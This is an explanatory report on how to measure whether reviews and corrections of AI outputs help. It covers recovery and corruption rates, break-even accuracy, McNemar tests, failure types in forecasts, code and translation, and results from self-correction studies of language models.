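# Measuring whether a correction to an AI output helped, and how it failed

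## What counts as a correction and the ways it can fail

A correction is a change that a reviewer makes to an AI system's output. For example, a planner raises a machine-generated sales forecast because she knows a promotion is coming, a translator replaces a word in a machine translation, or one language model replaces a line in a program written by another. Companies and researchers add a review step because they expect it to remove errors, and it often does. But it can also leave errors in place, introduce new ones, or replace one error with another, and someone who sees only the final output cannot tell which happened.

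Measuring whether a correction helped requires a base output, a corrected output and a reference. The base output is what the AI system produced before any change. The corrected output is the result of the review. The reference is the standard both are judged against, such as the number of units a shop actually sold, a set of tests a program has to pass, or an expert's translation. The corrector is the person or model that reviews the base output and may also change it.

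The base output is the easiest of these to lose, because a planning system that stores only the final number overwrites it. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for human-supervised pharmaceutical sales forecasting, stores the baseline, machine, adjusted and published forecasts separately. An analyst can then subtract each stage's error from the previous stage's error to see what that stage contributed.

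### Changing nothing also counts

Approving an AI output without changing it is a decision that can be wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly read from it, and participants had to say whether the value was correct. The scoring gave full credit for accepting a right value and counted accepting a wrong one as a failure.

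Critic models, which look for errors in an output and sometimes repair them, should be evaluated the same way. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) tested one that compared computer-generated images with their text prompts. The critic could keep each image, edit it or refer it for review, and referred images were not altered. Of 1,324 images that did not match their prompts, the critic kept 164 and referred 462, so nearly half of the faulty images came through unchanged. Scoring only the edits would miss these images. How bad a referral is depends on whether someone then reviews the image, and in this set-up nobody did.

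A test of corrections should include outputs that were already right, because a correction can make them wrong, and a test on known failures alone would miss that damage. *MemDoctor* (2026), on repairing faults in the memory of AI agents, defines the net gain as the number of answers that turned right minus the number that turned wrong, divided by the total number of answers. The recovery rate (the share of wrong outputs that become right) and the corruption rate (the share of right outputs that become wrong) measure the two changes separately.

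### Whether the output got better, and how the correction failed

People often treat whether a correction went in the right direction and whether it reduced the error as the same question, but the answers can differ. Suppose an AI system forecasts sales of 100 units and the shop sells 110. If a planner raises the forecast to 130, she is right that it was too low, but she doubles the error from 10 to 20. Raising it to 120 would leave the error at 10, and raising it to 115 would halve the error even though the forecast would still be too high.

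The same problem arises when outputs are simply right or wrong. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer model accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 59. Nine of those answers went from wrong to right, three went from right to wrong, 23 went from one wrong answer to another, and 24 did not change. Accuracy rose from 52 to 58 percent, a gain too small to be statistically significant on 100 problems. The accuracy figure leaves out the 23 cases in which the reviewer correctly rejected an answer but the revision was still wrong. A developer trying to improve the system needs to know about these cases, because a better error detector would not have helped.

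### The types of failure

A wrong-direction correction moves the output away from the right answer. If the output is a number, the change has the wrong sign. The nearest counterpart in code and text is a wrong repair, where the corrector finds a real error but replaces it with another.

Overcorrection means changing more than was needed. It can be needless, when the corrector changes something that was right, or excessive, when a change was needed but the corrector went too far. Undercorrection leaves all of an error in place (a missed error) or part of it (a partial correction).

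Three small cases illustrate these. In the first, an AI system forecasts sales of 100 units, and the shop sells 120. In the second, a Python function should return the percentage of exam scores that are 50 or higher, but the AI system has written `return sum(s > 50 for s in scores) / len(scores)`, which wrongly leaves out scores of exactly 50 and doesn't multiply by 100. In the third, the German sentence "Der Vertrag läuft am 3. Juli aus" means that the contract expires on 3 July, but the machine translation reads "The contract starts on 3 June."

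| Failure | Sales forecast | Python function | Translated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction, or wrong repair | The planner cuts the forecast to 90 | `s > 50` becomes `s > 49`, so a score of 49.5 now passes | "starts" becomes "is renewed" |
| Overcorrection, needless | The forecast was already 120, and the planner raises it to 135 | The function was already right, and the reviewer adds rounding, so 66.7 becomes 67 | The translation already said "expires", and the editor prefers "ends" |
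| Overcorrection, excessive | The planner raises the forecast to 150 | The reviewer fixes both bugs and rewrites the whole function with new names | "We wish to remind you that the agreement comes to an end on 3 July" |
| Undercorrection, missed | The planner leaves it at 100 | The reviewer approves the code | The editor approves the sentence |
| Undercorrection, partial | The planner raises the forecast to 110 | The reviewer fixes the comparison and forgets the 100 | "The contract expires on 3 June" |

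Failures in the same row can differ greatly in how much harm they do. The needless rounding breaks a working function, while replacing "expires" with "ends" wastes a little of the editor's time. Raising the forecast to 110 halves the error, but the half-repaired function returns 0.67 instead of 66.7 and still fails its tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a test of how language models repair programs, criticizes scoring by tests alone because a model that fixes one of several bugs gets the same score as a model that fixes none.

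Older scoring methods for grammar correction counted both wrong repairs and needless edits as false positives, as Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *CLEME2.0*. In one of their examples, a system changes "were" to "was" where the expert made a different change, so the system found a real error but corrected it wrongly. In another, a system inserts "of" where the expert left the sentence alone, so there was no error to correct.

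Wrong repairs, which go by names such as "miscorrection" and "wrong-correction", are common. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined language models that revised answers to mathematics and science questions, either alone or in debate with other models. Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, between 53 and 94 percent of changed answers were wrong after the change, and nearly all of these had been wrong before it too. The count is somewhat rough because Nilayam and colleagues treated every changed answer as a detected error, though a model may also change its answer by chance or by solving the problem again.

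One correction can also contain more than one failure. In *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026), a language model adjusted the forecasts of a separate forecasting model using information such as promotions or expected electricity load. *JudgeCast* describes failures that include "Incorrect Adjustment Direction" and "Unnecessary Adjustment", which match the wrong-direction and needless cases above. It also describes hourly electricity price forecasts where the needed correction changed sign partway through the period, but the model kept adjusting in the same direction. Such an adjustment helps in some hours and goes in the wrong direction in others, so each hour needs its own label.

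### Direction and distance

Failed corrections to numerical forecasts are easy to classify because a number can only be adjusted up or down. Kwon and colleagues subtract the base forecast from the observed value to get the adjustment that would have made the forecast exactly right. If the actual adjustment has the opposite sign, it went the wrong way. If it has the same sign, its size shows whether it fell short or overshot. If the base forecast was already exactly right, neither direction is correct and any adjustment is needless. They keep an adjustment as an example for later forecasts only if it made the forecast more accurate than the base forecast.

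A correction can go in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), which tests language models on deciding how much stock to order before demand is known, sorts each adjustment as "No Change", "Toward Demand" or "Away from Demand". GPT-4 and a small Llama model made disproportionately large adjustments after small errors, which the label "Toward Demand" would not show.

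Code and text have no such line, so there is no good way to decide whether "The contract is renewed" is further from "The contract expires" than "The contract starts" was. Counting the words or lines that a corrector changed is useful for measuring over-editing, but the count is a poor measure of how wrong the result is, because changing one character can break a program and changing two hundred lines can leave its behaviour the same. There is also usually more than one right answer. If a picture should show a dog to the left of a bench, an editor can move the dog or the bench, so Agarwal and colleagues describe their reference instruction as one valid edit among several.

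When the error comes down to a number, a correction does have a direction, which can be wrong. When an image showed too few objects, the critic that Agarwal and colleagues tested asked for objects to be removed 84 times and added only 33 times. The software that counted the objects may have missed some, which could explain part of this. If the counts are right, the critic detected a problem in those 84 cases but asked for a change that would make it worse.

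### What "overcorrection" means

The literature uses this word for at least three different things, and a reader who compares figures across papers can go badly wrong.

Beck and colleagues use "overcorrection" to mean rejecting a right answer, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses it the same way. Jin and Chen asked language models whether a program met its written requirement, and counted every "no" to a correct program as overcorrection. GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of the correct programs in a standard set of short Python problems when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73 percent when it also had to explain a rejection and supply a fix. These rates measure mistaken verdicts, which may not lead to any change in the program.

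In forecasting, overcorrection naturally means that the planner moved the number in the right direction but past the target. In work on code, the concern is often rewriting too much. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* instructed every model to make minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex's programs passed their tests 76 percent of the time, but on average only about 40 percent of its edits were needed for the repair, even with an allowance of two extra lines per bug.

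The denominators differ too. Beck and colleagues divide the rejected right answers by all right answers, while Ye and colleagues divide the needless edits by all edits the system made. A system that makes only two edits in a thousand correct passages, both needless, would score 0.2 percent by the first method and 100 percent by the second.

In this report, "overcorrection" means more change than the error required. "Needless change" and "overshoot" are more specific terms, used where the distinction matters, and "over-editing" means overcorrection in code and text, even when the result is still right. A reviewer who objects to a correct output makes a false rejection, which becomes an overcorrection only if the output then changes. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini falsely rejected 18 of its own correct answers. The revision returned the same answer in 15 of those cases and a wrong answer in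 the other three.

### The steps of a correction, and who carries them out

To correct an output, someone has to detect an error, diagnose it, and repair it. They can miss the error, or see one that isn't there and make a needless change. A bad diagnosis or a bad repair can move a number in the wrong direction or put the wrong word in a sentence, so a wrong correction alone doesn't show which step failed.

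An AI can miss an error or fail to repair one it has detected, and these failures add up. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their own work almost every time. They detected 61 percent of their wrong solutions and repaired 49 percent of those, so roughly three in ten wrong solutions ended up right.

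The steps are a way of analysing corrections, and a model does not have to follow them in order. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on school mathematics. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong, but it corrected 29 percent of them when told to check its work. Li attributes this to the model sometimes solving the problem again and happening to get it right. The study is small, with 346 errors in all, but it is a good reason not to assume that a corrector understood an error because it fixed it.

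The corrector can be a person, which is the oldest case, a separate critic model, or the same model revising its own work. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Tanveer compared the two kinds of model review on identical solutions. Gemini falsely rejected 18 of its own 52 correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b, a reviewer from another model family, falsely rejected one and raised accuracy from 52 to 64 percent. Gemini also caught more of the real errors, which shows that how well a reviewer tells right from wrong matters separately from how readily it objects. The comparison covered only one pair of models on 100 problems, so it does not settle whether outside review is better in general.

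The corrector is often two systems, one that writes the feedback and one that makes the change. In Tanveer's pipeline, the reviewer only writes a critique, and the first model revises the output. In the system that Agarwal and colleagues studied, a critic writes the instruction and an image editor carries it out. It is then premature to blame the critic for a bad result, because the instruction may have been fine. Error counts for human reviewers can also mislead. *Phorecaster365* mentions that managers may give the hard cases to particular people. Those people will then have more errors recorded against them, whether or not they caused any.

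## Counting errors fixed against errors introduced

When an output can only be right or wrong, a review has four possible results. A right output stays right or becomes wrong, and a wrong output stays wrong or becomes right. To count them, an evaluator scores every output against the same reference before and after the review. Tanveer's experiment, in which Gemini reviewed its own solutions to 100 olympiad problems, gives this table:

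| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 49 | 3 | 52 |
| Wrong before | 9 | 39 | 48 |

The recovery rate is 9 out of 48, or 19 percent, and the corruption rate is 3 out of 52, or 6 percent.

Call the initial accuracy p, the recovery rate c and the corruption rate g. A share 1 − p of the outputs starts out wrong, and a fraction c of those becomes right, which adds (1 − p)c to the accuracy. A share p starts out right, and a fraction g of those becomes wrong, which takes away pg. So:

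change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pg

For Gemini this is 0.48 × 0.1875 − 0.52 × 0.0577, or 0.09 − 0.03, which is the six-point gain. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, treats the equation as an accounting identity. It holds exactly for any set of outputs scored twice, regardless of how the model revises. Using the rates to predict results on other problems or in a second round does require assumptions.

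### Why accurate systems are hard to improve

A correction step breaks even when (1 − p)c equals pg. Solving for the recovery rate gives:

c = g × p / (1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of right outputs for each wrong one, and it grows quickly as accuracy rises. Here is the recovery rate that a corrector needs if it spoils 3 percent of right outputs:

| Initial accuracy | Right outputs per wrong output | Recovery rate needed to break even |
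|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3% |
| 75% | 3 | 9% |
| 90% | 9 | 27% |
| 95% | 19 | 57% |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible (297%) |

If a system is already 95 percent accurate, a corrector that spoils 3 in 100 right answers has to fix more than half of all errors to keep accuracy from falling. Reitich notes that at this accuracy, even fixing every error can't make up for spoiling more than one in 19 right answers.

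Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answer questions and then revise their answers without new information. Results from two of the models show how much the net effect of revision depends on how many answers were right to begin with. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers and broke 44 of its 230 right ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the larger Llama-3.1-70B fixed 122 of its 349 wrong answers and broke 159 of its 2,921 right ones.

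Both models corrected 35 percent of their errors. The small model changed 19.1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5.4 percent for the large model, yet the small model's accuracy rose 25.5 points and the large model's fell 1.1. The small model started at 17 percent accuracy, so it had few right answers to lose. The large model started at 89 percent and would have needed to correct 46 percent of its errors to break even.

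The small model's 17 percent is oddly low for school problems. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the scoring program can't read it, so in some of the 381 recoveries the model may have only fixed the format of its answer.

Recovery may also get harder as accuracy rises. In Li's test of older models, 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, which a model can often fix by checking its arithmetic. For the more accurate DeepSeek model, the share was 22 percent, and more of its errors were in its logic or its setup of the problem. If this holds generally, a more accurate system needs a higher recovery rate to break even, but its errors are harder to fix.

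### What before-and-after totals leave out

Many evaluations publish only the accuracy before and after revision. An early and much-cited example is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 reviewed and revised its answers to 200 school mathematics problems without outside feedback. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. The models are long out of date, but the numbers still illustrate how totals can hide how many errors were fixed and how many were introduced.

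A fall of eight means corruptions outnumbered recoveries by eight. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so GPT-4 may have recovered none and corrupted eight right answers, or recovered all nine and corrupted 17. As Reitich points out, the totals are therefore compatible with any recovery rate from 0 to 100 percent. They do limit the corruption rate to between 4 and 9 percent. The difference matters to a developer because a model that fixes all its errors needs only to corrupt fewer right answers, while a model that fixes none is of little use as a corrector.

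Huang and colleagues also charted how answers changed after two rounds. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the school problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a correct answer wrong than fixed an incorrect one.

Earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to the answer key, which the researchers had used to stop the revision as soon as an answer was right. Stopping this way requires the key, and anyone who has it doesn't need the model's answer. It also prevents right answers from becoming wrong, so g is zero and a single recovery raises accuracy. With the key, GPT-4 went from 191 to 195 correct answers. Reitich observes that, because g is zero, these totals are enough to show that the procedure recovered exactly four of the nine errors.

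Huang and colleagues also argued that revision should be compared with other uses of the same computing, not only with no revision. They had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to the school problems. With nine responses per problem, the debate reached 83.0 percent accuracy, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent.

Net figures are still common. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared many correction methods and reported the change in accuracy for each. On average, accuracy rose by 12.7 points on GPQA, a set of hard questions where the models had started at 19 percent, and fell by 1.4 points on GSM8K, where they had started at 86 percent. This pattern would follow from the identity even if the methods fixed and spoiled answers at the same rates on both sets. The methods could equally be better at fixing answers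 to hard questions, and the four counts would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

### Could the difference be chance?

In Gemini's table, the review turned nine wrong answers right and three right answers wrong. The other 88 answers don't help show whether the review fixes more than it breaks. If it were equally likely to do either, each of the 12 changes would be like a coin toss. The chance of three or fewer heads in 12 tosses is (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 4,096, or 7.3 percent. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives 14.6 percent. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this figure is below 5 percent, so Gemini's six-point gain could easily be luck.

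This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which is rather too cautious with small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For Gemini, the mid-p test gives a p-value of 9.2 percent, which is still not significant.

The same net gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed. A net gain of six gives a p-value of 3.1 percent on the exact test if it comes from six recoveries and no corruptions, but about 50 percent if it comes from 30 recoveries and 24 corruptions. GPT-4's net loss of eight answers is ambiguous for the same reason. The p-value is 0.8 percent if GPT-4 recovered none and corrupted eight, but 17 percent if it recovered nine and corrupted 17. The published totals therefore aren't enough to tell whether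 the loss was larger than chance would produce.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If an evaluator runs each problem five times and enters the runs as five separate problems, the result will look more convincing than it should.

### The rates change with the procedure

Reitich's main experiment is strong evidence against treating the recovery and corruption rates as traits of a model that make it a good or bad corrector. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved the same 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after reading the other's worked solutions.

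| Model solving again | Solution it had read | Wrong answers recovered | Right answers corrupted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral's | 32 of 81 (40%) | 114 of 419 (27%) | 83.8% → 67.4% |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2's | 263 of 327 (80%) | 10 of 173 (6%) | 34.6% → 85.2% |

The stronger solver got much worse with the weaker one's help, and the weaker solver ended up slightly ahead of its helper. Heavy reliance on the solution each model had read would produce something like this, though the counts can't show why an answer changed. Reitich asked the models to solve a problem again with help, not to criticise each other's work, and a critic model might behave differently.

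Reitich found a similar harm when a model revised code. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 Python programs that it had written and that passed their tests. Given only the task and the program, it broke 28. When Reitich added material that Mistral had produced for the same task, it broke 100. Of the programs that failed under only one condition, 83 failed with the extra material and 11 without it, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because every program worked at the start, the test measures only errors introduced. The same material might have helped with broken programs.

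The order of the options can also matter. In another of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 school problems, and a third model, Qwen 2.5, picked one. Llama's first answer was the base output. Qwen kept it 79 percent of the time when it was also listed first, but only 28 percent of the time after Reitich shuffled the list. The estimated recovery rate rose from 26 to 35 percent and the corruption rate from 2 to 8 percent. Accuracy fell only from 79.5 to 77 percent, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

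The wording of the request also affects how many errors are fixed and how many are introduced. Zhang asked 11 models to revise their answers, using five instructions that ranged from a firm request to keep the first answer to a firm request to change it. The first answers were the same for all five. Every instruction lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Firmer instructions to switch added more corruptions than recoveries. Zhang ran this comparison only on BoolQ and gives no margins of error for it.

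The wording of the prompt can also help. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising. Its corruption rate fell from 2 percent to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2, so preventing corruption did little more than eliminate the loss. Liu and Meng think that real gains require a higher recovery rate, which probably has to come from training.

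The mix of easy and hard problems also affects how well these rates predict accuracy. Reitich measured the rates for Mistral, with Llama's help, on two samples of arithmetic problems and used them to predict its accuracy on a third. When the third sample had the same mix, the prediction was off by less than one point on average. When Reitich reweighted it so that only one level of difficulty counted, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level cut this to 3.8 points. A company that measures its reviewers on routine cases should therefore be wary of applying the results to difficult ones.

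### Results for newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, published all four counts for several more recent models that revised their own answers without outside feedback. They give each count as a share of all questions. Dividing by the share that was wrong or right at the start gives the two rates:

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Recovery rate | Corruption rate |
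|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Logic puzzles (SAT) | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Hard reasoning, multiple choice (BBEH) | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hard reasoning, multiple choice (BBEH) | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

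Revision turned more than a third of Claude Haiku's right answers into wrong ones, but it also corrected nearly as many wrong answers. Accuracy therefore fell by only half a point, even though many answers had changed.

DeepSeek had a corruption rate of 63 percent on multiple-choice questions that it mostly got wrong. Some of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, and a model that guesses again will often get those questions wrong. On tests like this one, a high corruption rate may be a poor measure of how often the model abandons right answers it has good grounds for.

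Solving one of the logic puzzles means finding a set of true and false values that satisfies a formula, which can be very hard, but checking a proposed answer is easy. Stav and colleagues tested five models, and none turned a right answer into a wrong one on more than 2.1 percent of the puzzles. The researchers suggest that these errors were rare because the answers are easy to check, but they note that this is only one test.

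Gemini 3 Pro's result on the reasoning questions is what the break-even rule predicts for a strong model. It needed a recovery rate of 18 percent to break even and achieved 25 percent, for a gain of one point that was not significant by the McNemar test.

Liu and Meng also found small effects in strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points from revising its answers, and GPT-5 lost accuracy. Among the models they tested, a corruption rate of about 0.5 percent separated those that lost accuracy from those that didn't. A threshold this low makes sense for models that already get most answers right, but it can't be general, because the small Llama model Zhang tested changed 19 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained accuracy.

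Companies have since released stronger models than any of these. The newer models will make few errors on easy tests, so measuring their recovery rate takes either much harder questions or a large number of easy ones.

### Revising more than once

If one round of revision helps, a developer may want to run several. Suppose that c and g stay the same in every round. Accuracy then rises as long as recoveries outnumber corruptions, falls when corruptions outnumber recoveries, and settles where the two are equal. Setting (1 − p)c equal to pg and solving for p gives:

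final accuracy = c / (c + g)

With a recovery rate of 35 percent and a corruption rate of 5 percent, repeated revision moves accuracy toward a limit of 0.35 / 0.40, or 87.5 percent, from any starting point. A system that starts at 75 percent rises to 80, 83 and then 84.8, while one that starts at 95 percent falls to 92, 90.2 and then 89.1. Each round closes 40 percent of the remaining gap because the two rates, c and g, sum to 0.40. The limit is also the break-even accuracy for a single round, so revising lowers the accuracy of a system that is already above it.

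Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this curve and compared it with five rounds of revision by eight models on eight sets of questions. They estimated the rates from one round, and the predicted curves came close to the observed ones. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value.

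Constant rates are a strong assumption. If half of a model's errors are slips that it always fixes on a second look, and the other half are misunderstandings that it never fixes, the recovery rate is 50 percent in the first round and zero in the second. The model hasn't changed, but only the misunderstandings are left. Yang and colleagues start from a single question, where a constant chance of recovery is more plausible because the model sees only its latest answer. They then assume that the average over all questions is constant too, although it can change as the mix of remaining errors changes. They acknowledge that the real process can be much more complex than their theory.

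Repeated code repair doesn't fit the assumption well, because some errors are much more likely to be fixed than others. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they tried up to ten times to repair their own programs. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another of the model's first attempts at the same task had passed. For 38 to 49 percent of the programs that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program ten times. More than half of the total improvement came on the first repair attempt, but that alone is weak evidence against the assumption, since constant rates also produce the largest gain in the first round.

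How soon the gains stop depends on the model and the kind of error. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, kept improving from round to round, while other models stalled early. Models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but left faulty algorithms in place. Li found that DeepSeek stopped improving after one round, with 20 percent of its errors corrected, while GPT-3.5 had corrected 68 percent and Claude 61 percent by the third round.

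The corruption rate can also change over time. Many systems stop revising an answer once the model accepts it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models in such a loop got worse over time at recognising the right answers still in it, presumably because the easily recognised ones had already left. Revision still corrected more answers than it made wrong.

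In several of the older results from Huang and colleagues, accuracy fell in the first round and rose in the second, which constant rates of fixing and introducing errors would not normally produce. On the school problems, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5 percent to 88.0, then rose to 90.0. The rise was only four questions out of 200, so it may be noise. On 1,221 commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1, then rose to 41.8. That rise was about 45 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

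Chaining different correction steps raises the same difficulty. Reitich had Mistral solve problems with Llama's help and then had Qwen check and repair the result. Multiplying the rates of the two steps mispredicted the final accuracy for some groups of problems, by 11 to 12 points in the worst cases. Using separate rates for each group reduced those errors to 6 and 2 points. Anyone who builds such a chain should also measure it from end to end.

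### Deciding when to revise

Since revision helps some answers and harms others, Zhang tested revising only where it is likely to help. The tests used gates, which are small programs that decide whether to ask for a revision. A gate uses information about the first answer, including how confident the model was and whether the answer was in a readable format. It learns from questions whose right answers are known. Because it decides before the second answer exists, it also saves the computation that the blocked revisions would have used.

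A gate has two simple rivals, never revising and always revising, and it has to beat both to be worth having. These are four of Zhang's results, as accuracy in percent:

| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

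Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The gate for the small Llama model seems to add 26 points when compared only with the first answers, but revising everything would have achieved nearly all of that gain. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the gate selected well, keeping useful revisions and blocking harmful ones. For Qwen3-Coder, it discarded a gain of almost 28 points.

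The opposite mistake is to compare a gate only with always revising. Reitich wrote a rule that would use Mistral's help for Llama only where the measured rates predicted a gain. They predicted a loss at every level of difficulty, so the rule never used the help. It scored 20 points higher than always using the help, but the same as never using it.

A gate's advantage over never revising is the number of recoveries it lets through minus the number of corruptions it lets through, divided by the number of questions. Its advantage over always revising is the number of corruptions it blocks minus the number of recoveries it blocks, also divided by the number of questions.

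Zhang also picked one of the three policies for each of 82 combinations of model and test, and in ten of those combinations the chosen policy still did worse than the first answers. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show in every case that the gate's training questions were separate from its test questions. The study left out commercial frontier models.

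All these comparisons treat one recovery as making up for one corruption, but a user may weigh them differently. Breaking a program that people already rely on can do more harm than leaving a faulty draft unrepaired. Zhang's formula allows for this with a weight, λ, the number of recoveries needed to make up for one corruption. Revision is then worthwhile only if (1 − p)c is greater than λpg, before counting the cost of running the model again. With a corruption rate of 3 percent and an initial accuracy of 75 percent, increasing λ from 1 to 3 raises the break-even recovery rate from 9 to 27 percent.

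Zhang's experiments count a corruption the same as a recovery, but the published counts show how much more a corruption could count before revising every answer stopped being worthwhile. For the small Llama model on GSM8K, with 381 recoveries and 44 corruptions, the limit is 8.7 times as much. For Olmo-3.1-32B on BoolQ, with 96 recoveries and 40 corruptions, the limit is only 2.4 times, even though the model seems far safer because it spoiled only 1.4 percent of its right answers. Anyone who thinks a corruption is three times as bad as a recovery is good would do better to keep Olmo's first answers.

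## Corrections to numbers: direction and size

Whether a correction to a number helped depends on how far the number was from the truth before and after the change. Counting how many right outputs became wrong reveals little, because a sales forecast, for example, is almost never exactly right. Most of the evidence comes from demand planning, where companies often keep the software's forecast, the planner's version and the actual sales.

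### The change as a share of the error

Let e be the true value minus the base output, which is the change that would have made the output exactly right. Let a be the change that the corrector made. The ratio r = a/e compares the two. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin introduced it, under the name β, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*

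Take the earlier example of a forecast of 100 units when the shop sells 120, so e is 20. Four planners might change the forecast like this:

| Corrected forecast | a | r | Absolute error | Squared-error gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | −0.5 | 20 → 30 | −500 | Wrong direction |
| 110 | +10 | 0.5 | 20 → 10 | +300 | Undercorrection |
| 130 | +30 | 1.5 | 20 → 10 | +300 | Overshoot that still helps |
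| 150 | +50 | 2.5 | 20 → 30 | −500 | Overshoot that harms |

The absolute error after the change is |1 − r| times the error before it. A correction therefore helps if r is between 0 and 2 and is perfect if r is 1. If r is 2, the forecast ends up as far above the truth as it had been below it.

The planners who chose 110 and 130 were equally accurate, and those who chose 90 and 150 were equally inaccurate. A company that looks only at accuracy can't tell a planner who is too timid from one who is too bold, although they need opposite advice.

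The gain in squared error is the old squared error minus the new one:

e² − (e − a)² = a(2e − a)

This measure is positive under the same conditions, but it counts large errors more heavily. It can be written as 2ea − a². Over many cases, the average of 2ea is high when the changes go the right way and are largest where the errors are largest. The average of a² is subtracted whether or not the changes go the right way. If the changes are unrelated to the errors, 2ea averages zero, and the corrector increases the average squared error by the average of a².

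The ratio r breaks down when the base output was already nearly right. If the forecast was 120, the shop sells 121 and a planner raises the forecast to 135, r is 15. If the shop sells exactly 120, r is undefined. Petropoulos and colleagues treat leaving an exact forecast alone as perfect and any change to it as a big loss, but then adding one unit counts the same as adding a thousand. It is better to decide in advance how small an error must be not to matter, such as less than one carton of stock. Any change to a forecast whose error is within that margin is needless, and the size of the change in units is more informative than r. The squared-error formula still works for an exact forecast, since the gain is −a² when e is zero.

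### Forecast value added

Planners call the improvement from a correction its forecast value added, which is the error before the correction minus the error after it. If a product's average error falls from 30 units to 24, the value added is 6 units.

Averaging this across products can mislead when their sales volumes differ widely. Suppose a company sells thousands of units of one product and small numbers of nine others. A planner cuts the error on the big product from 1,000 units to 900 and doubles the error on each small one from 5 to 10. The total error falls from 1,045 units to 990, even though nine of the ten forecasts got worse.

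Percentage errors remove the difference in scale, but a few extreme cases can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. If a shop forecasts sales of 10 units and sells one, the error is 900 percent. *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) advises against percentage errors for this reason, among others.

A safer method is to divide each product's mean absolute error after adjustment by its mean absolute error before. This ratio is the relative mean absolute error, and a value below 1 means the adjustments helped. The big product above scores 0.9 and each small one scores 2.

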